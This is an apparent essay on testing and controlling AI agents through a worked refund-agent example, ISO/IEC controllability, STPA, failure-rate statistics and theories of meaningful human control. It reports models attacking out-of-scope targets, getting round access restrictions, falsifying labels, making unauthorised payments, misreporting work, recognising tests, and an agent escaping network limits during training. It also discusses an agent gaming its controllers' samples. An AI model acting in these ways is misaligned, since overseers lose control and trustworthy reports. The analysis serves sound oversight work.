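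ISO/IEC also distinguishes being safe from working as specified. In its example, an AI system misjudges the risk that a loan applicant will fail to repay and blocks the loan. The system has failed to work as specified, but that failure does not make it unsafe. Conversely, if the shop's policy lets customers name any bank account for a refund, the agent may follow the policy exactly and pay a thief. The loan example is debatable because ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one without unwanted consequences, and the wrongly refused applicant has suffered one, so whoever lists the safe states has to decide whose losses count.

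### Testing the harness

The refund agent's harness suits this approach well. Assume it has four states and the clerk can give four commands. The table below gives the state that should follow each command in each state. It leaves out restarting the agent after a stop.

| Harness state | Approve | Pause | Resume | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Running | Paused | Running | Stopped |
| Waiting for approval | Running | Paused | Waiting | Stopped |
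| Paused | Paused | Paused | Running or waiting | Stopped |
| Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

A tester can put the harness into each state, give each command, and check the result on the screen and in the payment log. That makes 16 tests, including those where nothing should happen, such as approving a payment after the agent has stopped.

The cell for "resume" in the "paused" state has two possible answers. If the clerk pauses the harness while a 300-euro refund awaits her approval, "resume" should return it to waiting. If it returned to running instead, it might pay the refund without her approval. "Paused" therefore isn't a complete state in Kalman's sense, because it doesn't determine what "resume" should do. The programmer should split it into "paused while running" and "paused while waiting", which gives five states and 20 tests.

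The tester can also try to produce an out-of-control state by cutting the network connection, overloading the server or letting the clerk's login expire. Because the harness is ordinary software, an engineer can read its code to check that the table lists every transition. Passing these tests doesn't guarantee that a stop will arrive in time to prevent harm.

### Why the model's conduct has no such table

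ISO/IEC acknowledges that "unidentified states can always exist" in a system that contains a deep learning model, because nobody can determine all the model's outputs in advance. The specification also classifies uncertain states as unsafe. If unidentified states count as uncertain, such a system may always have unsafe states that nobody has listed.

The shop can't make the agent's conduct testable by naming two states of its own, "pays only for cracks" and "pays for seams as well". The distinction matters to the business, and each state could last for weeks, but the harness can't observe the difference because in both states it receives a call to pay 40 euros on an order for a kettle. There is also no defined operation that puts the agent into either state. The manager can write "do not pay for seams" in the system prompt, but that only makes such payments less likely.

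An agent can therefore pass every command test and still pay the wrong refunds. On Monday a tester runs the 20 tests 50 times each, and all 1,000 commands work. On Tuesday the agent mistakes a harmless seam for a crack in 30 complaints and pays 40 euros each time. The clerk can stop the agent at any moment, but her screen correctly shows "running" all day and gives her no reason to. At five o'clock she presses "stop" and the agent halts within a second. The system has met both of ISO/IEC's conditions throughout, but the shop has lost 1,200 euros.

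Command tests cover the operator's power to limit and stop the agent, because the harness can do both without the model's help. They reveal little about her power to redirect it, which operators also want. When the manager adds "a seam is not a crack" to the instructions, a test of the harness can confirm that the sentence reached the context, but someone has to show the agent lids to find out whether it now judges them correctly. A defender of the ISO/IEC specification could fairly reply that control tests aren't meant to assess the agent's judgment, and the specification itself claims only that controllability is a technical prerequisite of human oversight.

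The shop can apply these tests to some of the agent's conduct by making a daily cap a state of the harness. After ten kettle refunds in a day, the harness could switch to "restricted" and hold any further refunds for the clerk. A tester could check this with simulated refunds. On Tuesday, the cap would have held back 20 of the 30 payments.

### When the controller's picture is wrong

ISO/IEC adopts a common engineering definition of control as monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output, and correcting the difference. The controller must therefore know what output to expect. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in systems that include people, covers cases where the controller doesn't. It builds on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats accidents as failures of control, not only as failures of components. An accident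 can happen even when every component works as designed.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI. It describes a loop in which a controller gives commands, an actuator carries them to the controlled process, and a sensor returns information about that process. The controller also has a process model, which is her picture of how the process works and will respond. For the refund agent, the clerk is the controller, the harness provides the actuator and the sensor, and the agent's handling of complaints is the process. Her process model might be that the agent is reliable with kettles but careless with sale prices.

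The analysis has four steps. Analysts first decide which losses to prevent and which conditions could lead to them. They then draw the control loops. Next they look for unsafe control actions, which are commands, or missing commands, that could lead to harm. Finally they work out why a controller might give or omit such a command, or why a correct command might have no effect.

Barrett and colleagues demonstrate this with an invented case. An intelligence agency has legal access to the chats of people it suspects of planning attacks. An AI agent reads the chats and flags any in which someone seems to be planning a bombing, and an intelligence officer follows up the flags. Human controllers read samples of flagged and unflagged chats. They sometimes learn of a plot from other sources and can then check whether the agent flagged it. They can update the agent, add or exclude terms that trigger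 a flag, make it more sensitive to certain terms, or require extra screening. The loss they want to prevent is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody has identified.

The method looks for four kinds of unsafe control action. The last column applies them to refunds.

| Kind | Chat monitoring | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Controller leaves an inadequate agent in service | Clerk lets the agent go on paying for seams |
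| Given when not needed | Controller makes an unnecessary update, which causes errors elsewhere | Clerk halts justified refunds after a van accident |
| Given at the wrong time | Controller withdraws the agent too late | Clerk cancels a payment after the bank has sent it |
| Kept up for the wrong time | Controller wrongly believes the agent is safe again and reinstates it | Clerk restarts the agent before anyone has fixed the fault |

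### A correction that makes things worse

In one of the demonstration's scenarios, the agent finds patterns that indicate a bomb plot better than the controllers' list of terms, and starts using them instead. The controllers read a sample of chats, find unflagged ones that contain listed terms, and conclude that the agent is failing. They order it to return to the list, which makes it more likely to miss an attack.

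Suppose ten of the chats plan an attack, the listed terms occur in six of them, and the agent's patterns match nine of the ten. The correction reduces the number of plots detected from nine to six. The sample was accurate, the command arrived, and the agent obeyed it. The system has even improved by ISO/IEC's second condition, because the agent now follows an instruction it had been ignoring. The fault lies in the controllers' process model, in which good performance means flagging the listed terms.

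The controllers make a similar mistake when they decide that a particular term must always trigger a flag. The agent calculates that this would produce more false alarms than the officers can read, so it leaves the term unflagged, but the controllers notice and force the change. If the officers can read 100 flags a day and the new term adds 400, a real threat may wait in the queue for days.

These scenarios don't show that controllers should trust an agent that ignores its controllers. An agent that had become worse at recognising the terms would leave the same chats unflagged, and the controllers would be right to correct it. To distinguish the two cases, they need evidence that doesn't depend on their list, such as plots they learned of from other sources. If the agent flagged the chats about those plots, it may be detecting signs that the list misses. Such plots are rare, so this evidence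 would take a long time to collect.

In other scenarios the process model goes out of date. The suspects may adopt new code words, so the agent misses more threats while the controllers still rely on its earlier record. Threats may also go unnoticed during a delay between choosing a new setting and applying it. Or the controllers may miscalculate the error rate from their samples and correct a fault that doesn't exist.

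The most troubling scenarios involve an agent that influences what the controllers see. It might work out which outputs they will sample and behave well only in those, or it might alter a conversation so that its decision looks correct. The controllers could guard against this by sampling at random, after the agent has finished, from records it can't change. That wouldn't be enough for an agent whose training taught it to value privacy so highly that it fails to flag chats where a flag would identify someone. Random samples might reveal the missed threats, but the controllers would still have to work out why the agent missed them before choosing the right correction.

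### What STPA can and cannot establish

Barrett and colleagues found their framework straightforward to apply, but they applied it themselves to a case they had invented, so the demonstration can't show how many real failures the framework would catch. They cite work by Mylius in which STPA identified causes of failure that less structured methods might miss, but they don't compare it with other methods themselves. They acknowledge that no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list. Their version covers only a single loop with human controllers, during operation. It leaves out groups of interacting agents and controllers who use AI themselves, both of which a growing shop might soon have.

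The method also gives no probabilities, so the shop can use it to learn that a clerk might misjudge the agent, but not how often. The method's advantage over command tests is that it treats the clerk's beliefs as part of the system, so an analyst would ask what she thinks the agent does and how she would find out if its behaviour changed.

The earlier example of the replaced model shows why this is worth asking. The new model makes as many mistakes as the old one but scatters them, so a clerk who still reads only the refunds for sale items will find 7 or 8 a month instead of 40. Even though every button still works and every number on her screen is correct, she may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the new model is much better, and start checking less.

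Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a set procedure for managing changes, because controls tend to weaken unnoticed when nothing has gone wrong for a while. For the shop, this could mean also reading some full-price refunds. A monthly sample of 50 would contain between two and three errors on average under the new model and about 0.6 under the old one. Reviewers could easily miss that difference in any single month.

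## What repeated trials can and cannot establish

Command tests can't show whether the refund agent will follow the manager's new instruction, "a seam is not a crack". The shop can instead give the agent many complaints and count how often it breaks the instruction.

### Setting up a trial

The manager must first state the rule precisely enough for two people to agree on whether the agent has broken it. "Be careful with seams" is too vague, but "Do not refund an undamaged kettle" is precise enough if a clerk has already recorded from each photograph whether the kettle is damaged. The manager then draws complaints at random from last year's, and a programmer connects the agent to a copy of the order database and to simulated payment software. Each trial runs from the customer's first message to the agent's last output. A forbidden refund call counts as a violation even if the harness blocks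 it, because the trial is meant to measure the agent's conduct.

The manager should also fix the number of trials in advance. The agent will seem more reliable than it is if she stops as soon as the results look good, or if she rewrites the instruction after each violation and reruns the same complaints until the agent passes. After tuning an instruction on 300 complaints, she needs 300 new ones to test it.

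OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, reports repeated trials by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident, and simulated everything the model could reach. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. It often asked the user for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

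### The rule of three

Suppose the refund agent completes 300 trials without a violation. If $p$ is its true chance of a violation in one trial, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

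$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent makes no errors in $n$ independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is about $3/n$. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, describes this "rule of three" as very accurate for large $n$. After 300 trials without an error, the bound is 1 per cent, so a shop whose agent handles 20,000 refunds a year can't rule out 200 wrong ones.

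| Clean, independent trials | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in 20,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | about 5,200 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

The bound is only an upper limit, so the agent's true failure rate may be zero, but the shop can't infer that from a clean record. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* gives surgeons the same warning about operations that have so far gone well. To show that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 refunds, the shop needs about 30,000 clean trials.

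The bound rises to about 4.7/$n$ with one violation and about 6.3/$n$ with two. Astra's 2 violations in 500 runs are therefore compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.3 per cent, more than three times the observed 0.4 per cent.

A small test can easily miss a rare fault. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would have had a 60 per cent chance of showing no falsification ($0.9983^{300} \approx 0.60$). The older GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, often enough that almost any test would have revealed it.

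### Very rare failures

The shop may tolerate two wrong refunds a year, but not two deletions of its order database. Testing soon becomes impractical for failures that must almost never happen. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take for systems such as flight controls. If a program may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. A tester with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

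Repairing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

A refund agent is easier to test than a flight computer because it handles far fewer cases. At 30 seconds each, 30,000 trials take 250 hours of running time, which a programmer can divide among many copies of the agent. Deciding which answers were right takes more work, as Butler and Finelli also note. If a clerk needs two minutes per case, she will spend 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work.

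The shop might try to save work by adding a second model to check the first. Suppose the agent proposes a wrong refund in one case out of 100, and the second model misses one wrong refund out of 100. If the two fail independently, a wrong payment goes out once in 10,000 cases. But if both mistake the same seams for cracks, the rate could be close to one in 100.

Engineers similarly hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently, so that a vote could settle disagreements. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To claim one failure in 10,000, the shop therefore has to test the agent and its checker together, which again takes about 30,000 trials.

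### When real use differs from the test

The rule of three applies to the kind of case the tester sampled. Suppose the agent fails in 0.1 per cent of kettle complaints and 5 per cent of furniture complaints, and the manager tests only kettles. If a tenth of the real complaints are about furniture, the overall failure rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 0.59\%$$

That makes 118 failures in 20,000 refunds, where the manager would have expected 20. Statisticians call this difference between tested and real cases "distribution shift", and more kettle trials wouldn't reveal it.

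OpenAI's tests of Astra show how much results depend on the situation. In one test, researchers planted a forbidden target near the real one in very hard hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did. In another test, office software refused Astra access or displayed a warning, and Astra tried to get around the restriction in 19 per cent of runs. OpenAI warns that Astra's clean result in the first test doesn't establish how it would behave elsewhere.

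A test can also make an agent look worse than it will be in use. In simulated office work, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8 per cent of the relevant tests, or 4.3 per cent when it had a written policy on when to ask for confirmation. Either rate is uncomfortably high for an ordinary shop that wants an agent to pay refunds, but the shop can't use it as a forecast because OpenAI deliberately made the tasks confusing, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources.

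To get closer to real use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to coding agents. It kept each earlier conversation as it was, had the new model produce the next turn, and used another model to simulate the tools' responses. Its monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. A judge model asked to pick the real continuation from a pair picked Astra's simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time; 50 per cent would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from its customers'. The shop could replay last year's complaints in the same way, but those will also differ from next year's.

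Random sampling is also a poor guide to how the agent handles customers who are trying to cheat, because they choose their own cases and can try again. The security firm Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions could lead Astra into harmful actions. Allowing 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated an attack success rate of 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27 per cent for Sol. The shop needs separate trials in which someone persistently tries to get money out of the agent.

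### Three hundred copies of ten complaints

Suppose the manager finds only ten past complaints about seams and has a language model rewrite each one in 30 ways. She now has 300 trials, but if the agent treats all versions of a complaint alike, she has tested just ten situations. The exact upper bound for ten clean trials is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

or 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

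If the versions are only partly alike, the truth lies in between. Survey statisticians use an approximation for the effective number of independent trials:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of versions of each complaint, and $\rho$ ranges from 0, if the results for different versions are independent, to 1, if they are always the same. With 30 versions and a $\rho$ of only 0.1, the 300 trials provide as much information as about 77 independent trials, and the bound rises to 3.9 per cent.

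Repeats and rewordings are still worth running because they show how consistently the agent handles a known complaint. But the manager has to collect more situations to bound the agent's failure rate across all complaints.

### Testing a system that changes

A clean record applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and memory that was tested. If the supplier replaces the model, the shop can't assume that the old bound still holds, even if the new model scores better on public tests.

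OpenAI retests its models when it changes them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), about an October update, again covers respect for warnings and automated reviews. So does OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), about a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. When OpenAI revised some of its tests in September, it also ran Astra on the new versions. Otherwise, nobody could have told whether a different score came from a change in the model or in the test.

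A small retest can reliably reveal only a large change. If the failure rate jumps to 1 per cent, 300 trials have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure. If it rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the chance is only about one in four, although the shop will make ten times as many mistakes.

An agent with memory can change during the test. The programmer can wipe its memory after each trial to keep conditions constant, but those trials don't test how the agent will behave after six months of taking notes. It would be better to run some trials with memories copied from the agent in use.

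### Agents that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when something in its context suggests that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in an experimental training run.

Newer models show more awareness of being tested. When Apollo tested Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning showed this awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6 per cent. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct it had found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, partly because of this awareness and partly because it had little time. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra's rate of awareness was only 9.6 per cent, so tests built from real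 work seem to be harder to recognise as tests. The rate in the original work was lower still, at 0.76 per cent, although several models had done that work.

If the refund agent recognised 41 per cent of its 300 trials as tests, the manager might discard those and count only the other 177, which would raise the bound from 1 to 1.7 per cent. But she can discard only the trials in which the agent's reasoning mentions a test, and it may recognise others without writing this down. OpenAI found that Astra can do more without written reasoning than earlier models, and has more control over what it writes, so counts like Apollo's may be too low.

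Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. When OpenAI excluded the replayed tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. The AI Security Institute is still studying whether Astra attacked outside targets because it took them for simulations. If so, the attacks would be weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones.

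The shop has an advantage here because it can test the agent in its ordinary work. It can have mystery customers order real kettles and then complain about harmless seams. The agent would have few clues that these complaints were tests, but making thousands of them would cost too much.

### Samples of staff and software

One could reasonably reply that the shop doesn't ask this much of anyone else. It hires a clerk after an interview and a few weeks' trial, without a list of everything she might do, and an auditor checks only a sample of its invoices. Engineers also test complex software by sampling. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing, most strongly for systems with the highest safety requirements. According to the standard, however, such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.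 Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

A demand for proof of zero failures would rule out people and most software as well. An agent is even easier to test than a clerk, who can't answer 30,000 practice complaints before her first day. But an employer also knows a lot about people that doesn't come from testing them. A clerk who handles complaints about kettles sensibly will probably not send a customer ten refunds because of an odd sentence in a product review. Ten clerks also tend to make different mistakes, and each works slowly enough for a colleague to notice, while ten copies of an agent may all make the same mistake on the same afternoon.

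Whether a sample is enough therefore depends on how much damage a failure can do. The harness limits each payment to 100 euros, so 200 wrong refunds a year would cost the shop at most 20,000 euros, which the manager can compare with a clerk's salary. She can't make that comparison for an agent that can delete the order database, and would do better to remove that ability than to test how rarely the agent uses it.

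### Starting small and counting mistakes

The shop can continue the trial after launch, using real complaints instead of simulated ones. At first it might give the agent 300 refunds and have a clerk check each one before the bank sends it. If they are all correct, it could go on to 3,000. Expanding in stages limits the damage if the earlier tests missed something. OpenAI similarly required Astra to pass alignment tests and then a period of restricted internal use before more employees could use it as a coding agent.

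Even then, the shop handles only 20,000 refunds a year, so it needs 18 months to collect 30,000, and the supplier will probably have replaced the model before that.

Counts of reported incidents can be misleading because people report only what they notice. A customer will complain if the agent refuses a valid claim, but has good reason to stay silent after receiving 40 euros for an undamaged kettle. If the shop notices only 5 per cent of wrong payments, three reported cases suggest about 60 in total. The manager will get a much better figure if a clerk checks 300 randomly chosen refunds each month, whether or not anyone complained.

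A live count also protects the shop only if someone acts on it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run did not end until about two and a half hours later.

### The model that OpenAI held back

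Trials can also change a developer's decision to release a model. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user for permission, used external tools when it was unsafe to do so, or misreported what it had done.

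The same model had got better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A shop that chose its model by the share of complaints it resolved might have preferred GPT-6.1.

OpenAI could act on these results without knowing the exact failure rate, because a few violations prove that a model is capable of them. Trials without violations can't prove that a model is incapable of them, however many are run. The decision also depended on where OpenAI set its threshold, and Jain's quoted remarks include no number that outsiders could check.

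OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the two-month interval as time to establish stronger safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its similar scores are weaker evidence that it will behave as well in use.

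## The philosophical test: does the system respond to human reasons

Suppose the refund agent turns down the customer with the cracked kettle lid, and the customer asks who is to blame. The failure rate from the manager's trials doesn't answer that question. Philosophers usually approach it through control, on the principle that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they controlled.

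### Matthias's responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines break the usual link between control and responsibility. An ordinary machine's operating manual specifies how it will behave, so a person who follows the manual can predict the result, and therefore has control of the machine and is responsible for what it does. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

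Matthias's argument about learning machines has five premises:

1. Programmers no longer write such a machine's behaviour line by line, and they can't read what a trained neural network has stored.
2. The machine's surroundings increasingly shape its behaviour.
3. To adapt, it has to learn while it works, so it will inevitably make mistakes while it works.
4. People often can't supervise it, because it has more information than they do, works too fast or would cost too much to watch.
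5. Society can't do without such machines.

He concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible. This is the responsibility gap. In one of his examples, an elevator system that learns from the traffic in an office tower makes an executive miss an important meeting by leaving him waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, even if it can prove that the system will eventually minimise overall waiting times.

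In a footnote, Matthias rejects a statistical answer. Even if 97 per cent of elevators operate within 1 per cent of their best performance, that doesn't guarantee that a particular elevator won't make a mistake, so he thinks the statistic doesn't help decide who is responsible. The manager's 300 clean trials would presumably not satisfy him either.

The third premise fits current systems less well than the others. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) points out that developers of nearly all deployed systems, including large language models, fix the model's parameters before release. But nobody can predict how such a model will answer a given complaint either, so the gap doesn't depend on the model learning after release.

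The step from "nobody could predict this action" to "nobody controlled it" is a weaker point in the argument. Wheeler, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, argues in *Autonomy* that we can control something without controlling every cause that acts on it. A footballer who scores from a free kick by allowing for the wind has controlled the shot without controlling the wind. People also deliberately leave some choices to chance, as when tennis players spin a racquet to decide who serves.

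### Guidance control

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe guidance control, a kind of control that doesn't require prediction. They are compatibilists, who believe that people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes fully explain them. In their view, a person is responsible for an action if she had guidance control over it, and guidance control has two requirements.

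A person is fully responsible for an action only if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons. In a sufficiently broad range of situations, that mechanism must allow the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. For example, someone with agoraphobia may see that a person in the street needs help and agree that he ought to go, but his fear keeps him indoors. He recognises the reason but can't act on it, so he isn't fully responsible for staying inside. The test depends on what the mechanism that actually moved him would have done if the reasons had been different, not on whether he could have changed his fear.

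The mechanism must also be the person's own. She has to see that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly blame or praise her for the effects, and her evidence must support these views. A brainwashed person may respond very well to reasons but fail this requirement because the reasons are somebody else's.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts both requirements to machines. It treats a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, much as a pilot acts through an aircraft's instruments. The term "meaningful human control" had become popular in the debate on autonomous weapons before anyone had defined it precisely. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for it.

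The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts around it. "The system" includes people, software and procedures, so for refunds it covers the clerk and the harness as well as the model. The response must also be robust, an idea they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. They illustrate it with an image classifier that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies. It gave the right answers only because it was tracking the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, and it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

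The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and how its use may affect the world. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may justly blame her for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink when he knew he would drive.

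Neither tracking nor tracing requires fixed behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow probabilistic systems to satisfy tracking if they respond reliably enough for the purpose. Chance doesn't rule out tracing either, because a person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the outcome.

Fixed behaviour isn't sufficient for tracking, either. The old refund script was fully predictable, but it would have refunded a customer who ticked "arrived damaged" for an undamaged kettle, because it responded to the tick, much as the classifier responded to the snow.

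### Changing the reasons in a refund case

The shop can test tracking by changing one reason in a complaint, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as it should.

| Change | Conduct that tracks the reason | Conduct that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The receipt is a forgery | Refuses, or refers the case to the clerk | Pays, or refuses every photographed receipt |
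| A new policy gives half the price to customers who keep a damaged item | Offers 20 euros for a 40-euro kettle that the customer keeps | Still pays 40, or also halves refunds for returned items |
| The customer can't afford a new kettle until payday | Follows the shop's policy on hardship, if it has one | Ignores that policy, or pays anyone who sounds desperate |
| The customer is rude | No change | Pays less |

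Ordinary trials can miss a failure of this kind. Suppose 10 of 1,000 complaints come with a forged receipt and the other 990 are justified. An agent that pays everyone is right 99 per cent of the time, although it doesn't respond to forgery at all. Another agent that pays 97 per cent of the justified claims and 10 per cent of the forged ones is right only about 96.9 per cent of the time, but its payment rate falls by 87 percentage points when the receipt is forged. The first agent looks slightly better on a random sample, so the shop has to test matched pairs of genuine and forged receipts.

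The new policy is a different test because only the shop's reasons change, while the kettle and the customer stay the same. An agent could be excellent at detecting forgeries and still follow last month's policy.

Because tracking applies to the whole system, the model doesn't have to recognise every reason itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists. It may still be under meaningful human control if it drives in a separate lane without cyclists. Similarly, the shop could ignore receipts and have the harness look up each purchase in the order database, which would make forged receipts useless.

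### Who understands the agent

Suppose a software firm, the integrator, connected a developer's model to the shop's order and payment systems. The developer's engineers know from testing how the model tends to fail, but they assume operators will be responsible for what it does with money. The integrator's programmer knows which limits the harness enforces, but thinks refunds are the shop's responsibility. The manager knows customers will blame her, but she wrongly believes the agent can recognise any forged receipt.

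Together these people have all the necessary knowledge, but none of them meets both criteria, so tracing fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern in the military, where programmers may know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. More liability rules wouldn't be enough to fix this. The manager has to learn what the agent can't do, or someone who already knows has to accept responsibility for its use.

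Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot should before take-off. Designers have a duty not to make this check unduly difficult. A supplier that replaces the model without telling the shop fails in that duty, because the manager's understanding may be out of date without her knowing.

One suitable person anywhere in the chain is enough to meet the tracing condition. If the integrator's programmer understood the agent and accepted responsibility for its refunds, the condition would be met even if nobody at the shop understood the agent. The agent could then be under human control without being under its operator's control. To find out whether she has kept control herself, an operator should therefore ask whether she, or someone who works for her, meets both criteria.

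### Near and distant reasons

Tracking raises a similar question about whose reasons the system should respond to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human and relevant. They accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while it does wrong. If a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows can't comply with the laws of war, the weapon tracks her reasons, and she is clearly to blame. Similarly, an agent that refuses valid claims because the shop wants to save money may be under perfect control.

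*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) places the reasons that may conflict on a scale from near to distant. A driver's intention to steer right is near, because it is simple and closely precedes the movement. Her plan to go home is more distant, and the values and laws of her society are more distant still. All of them can explain the same turn of the wheel. People often have a distant reason without any near one, like a train passenger who wants to reach a city but has no view on the train's speed. The shop's manager also has only a distant reason when she tells the agent to settle complaints fairly and leaves the steps to it.

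Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal accident in 2016, when a Tesla in autopilot mode hit a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise. The car responded to the driver's near intentions, and would have slowed if he had braked, but it didn't respond to his more distant intention of arriving safely. When he ignored its warnings to take the wheel, it could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane, but its designers hadn't built it to do that.

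The shop's approval screen could have the same defect. It responds to the clerk's immediate intention each time she clicks "approve". But she also wants the shop not to lose money, and a system that tracked this goal would pause after she had approved 50 refunds, spending two seconds on each.

The scale helps a designer find reasons that a system ignores, but it doesn't rank them. If the manager wants every complaint closed today and consumer law entitles a customer to more time to return her kettle, the law should prevail even though it is the more distant reason. In the hardship case, the scale gives no answer if neither shop policy nor the law covers it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that designers still have to make such moral choices.

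### What people want and what they have reason to do

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) points out that the word "reason" is ambiguous. It can refer to motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that lead someone to act, or to normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one.

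Much of the literature treats tracking as a response to people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues this is a mistake because it doesn't fit the theory of responsibility behind the tracking condition. A drug addict acts on a motivating reason, her craving, but we say she lacks control because she can't respond to normative reasons, the good reasons she has to stop. A system under meaningful human control should therefore track normative reasons too.

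This is awkward for an operator. Suppose the manager wrongly believes that a certain kettle's lid can't crack, and tells the agent to refuse all claims for cracked lids as fraud. An agent that tracks her motivating reasons refuses an honest customer, while one that tracks the facts pays the customer against her instruction. With the second agent, she has less control in the ordinary sense, even if the decision is better. Veluwenkamp's reading is also hard to reconcile with the unlawful attack, where the weapon counts as controlled because it follows the commander's bad reasons.

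An agent can avoid this dilemma by sending the manager the photograph of the cracked lid and asking her to reconsider. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition supports this solution because it also requires the system to keep people's beliefs in line with the facts.

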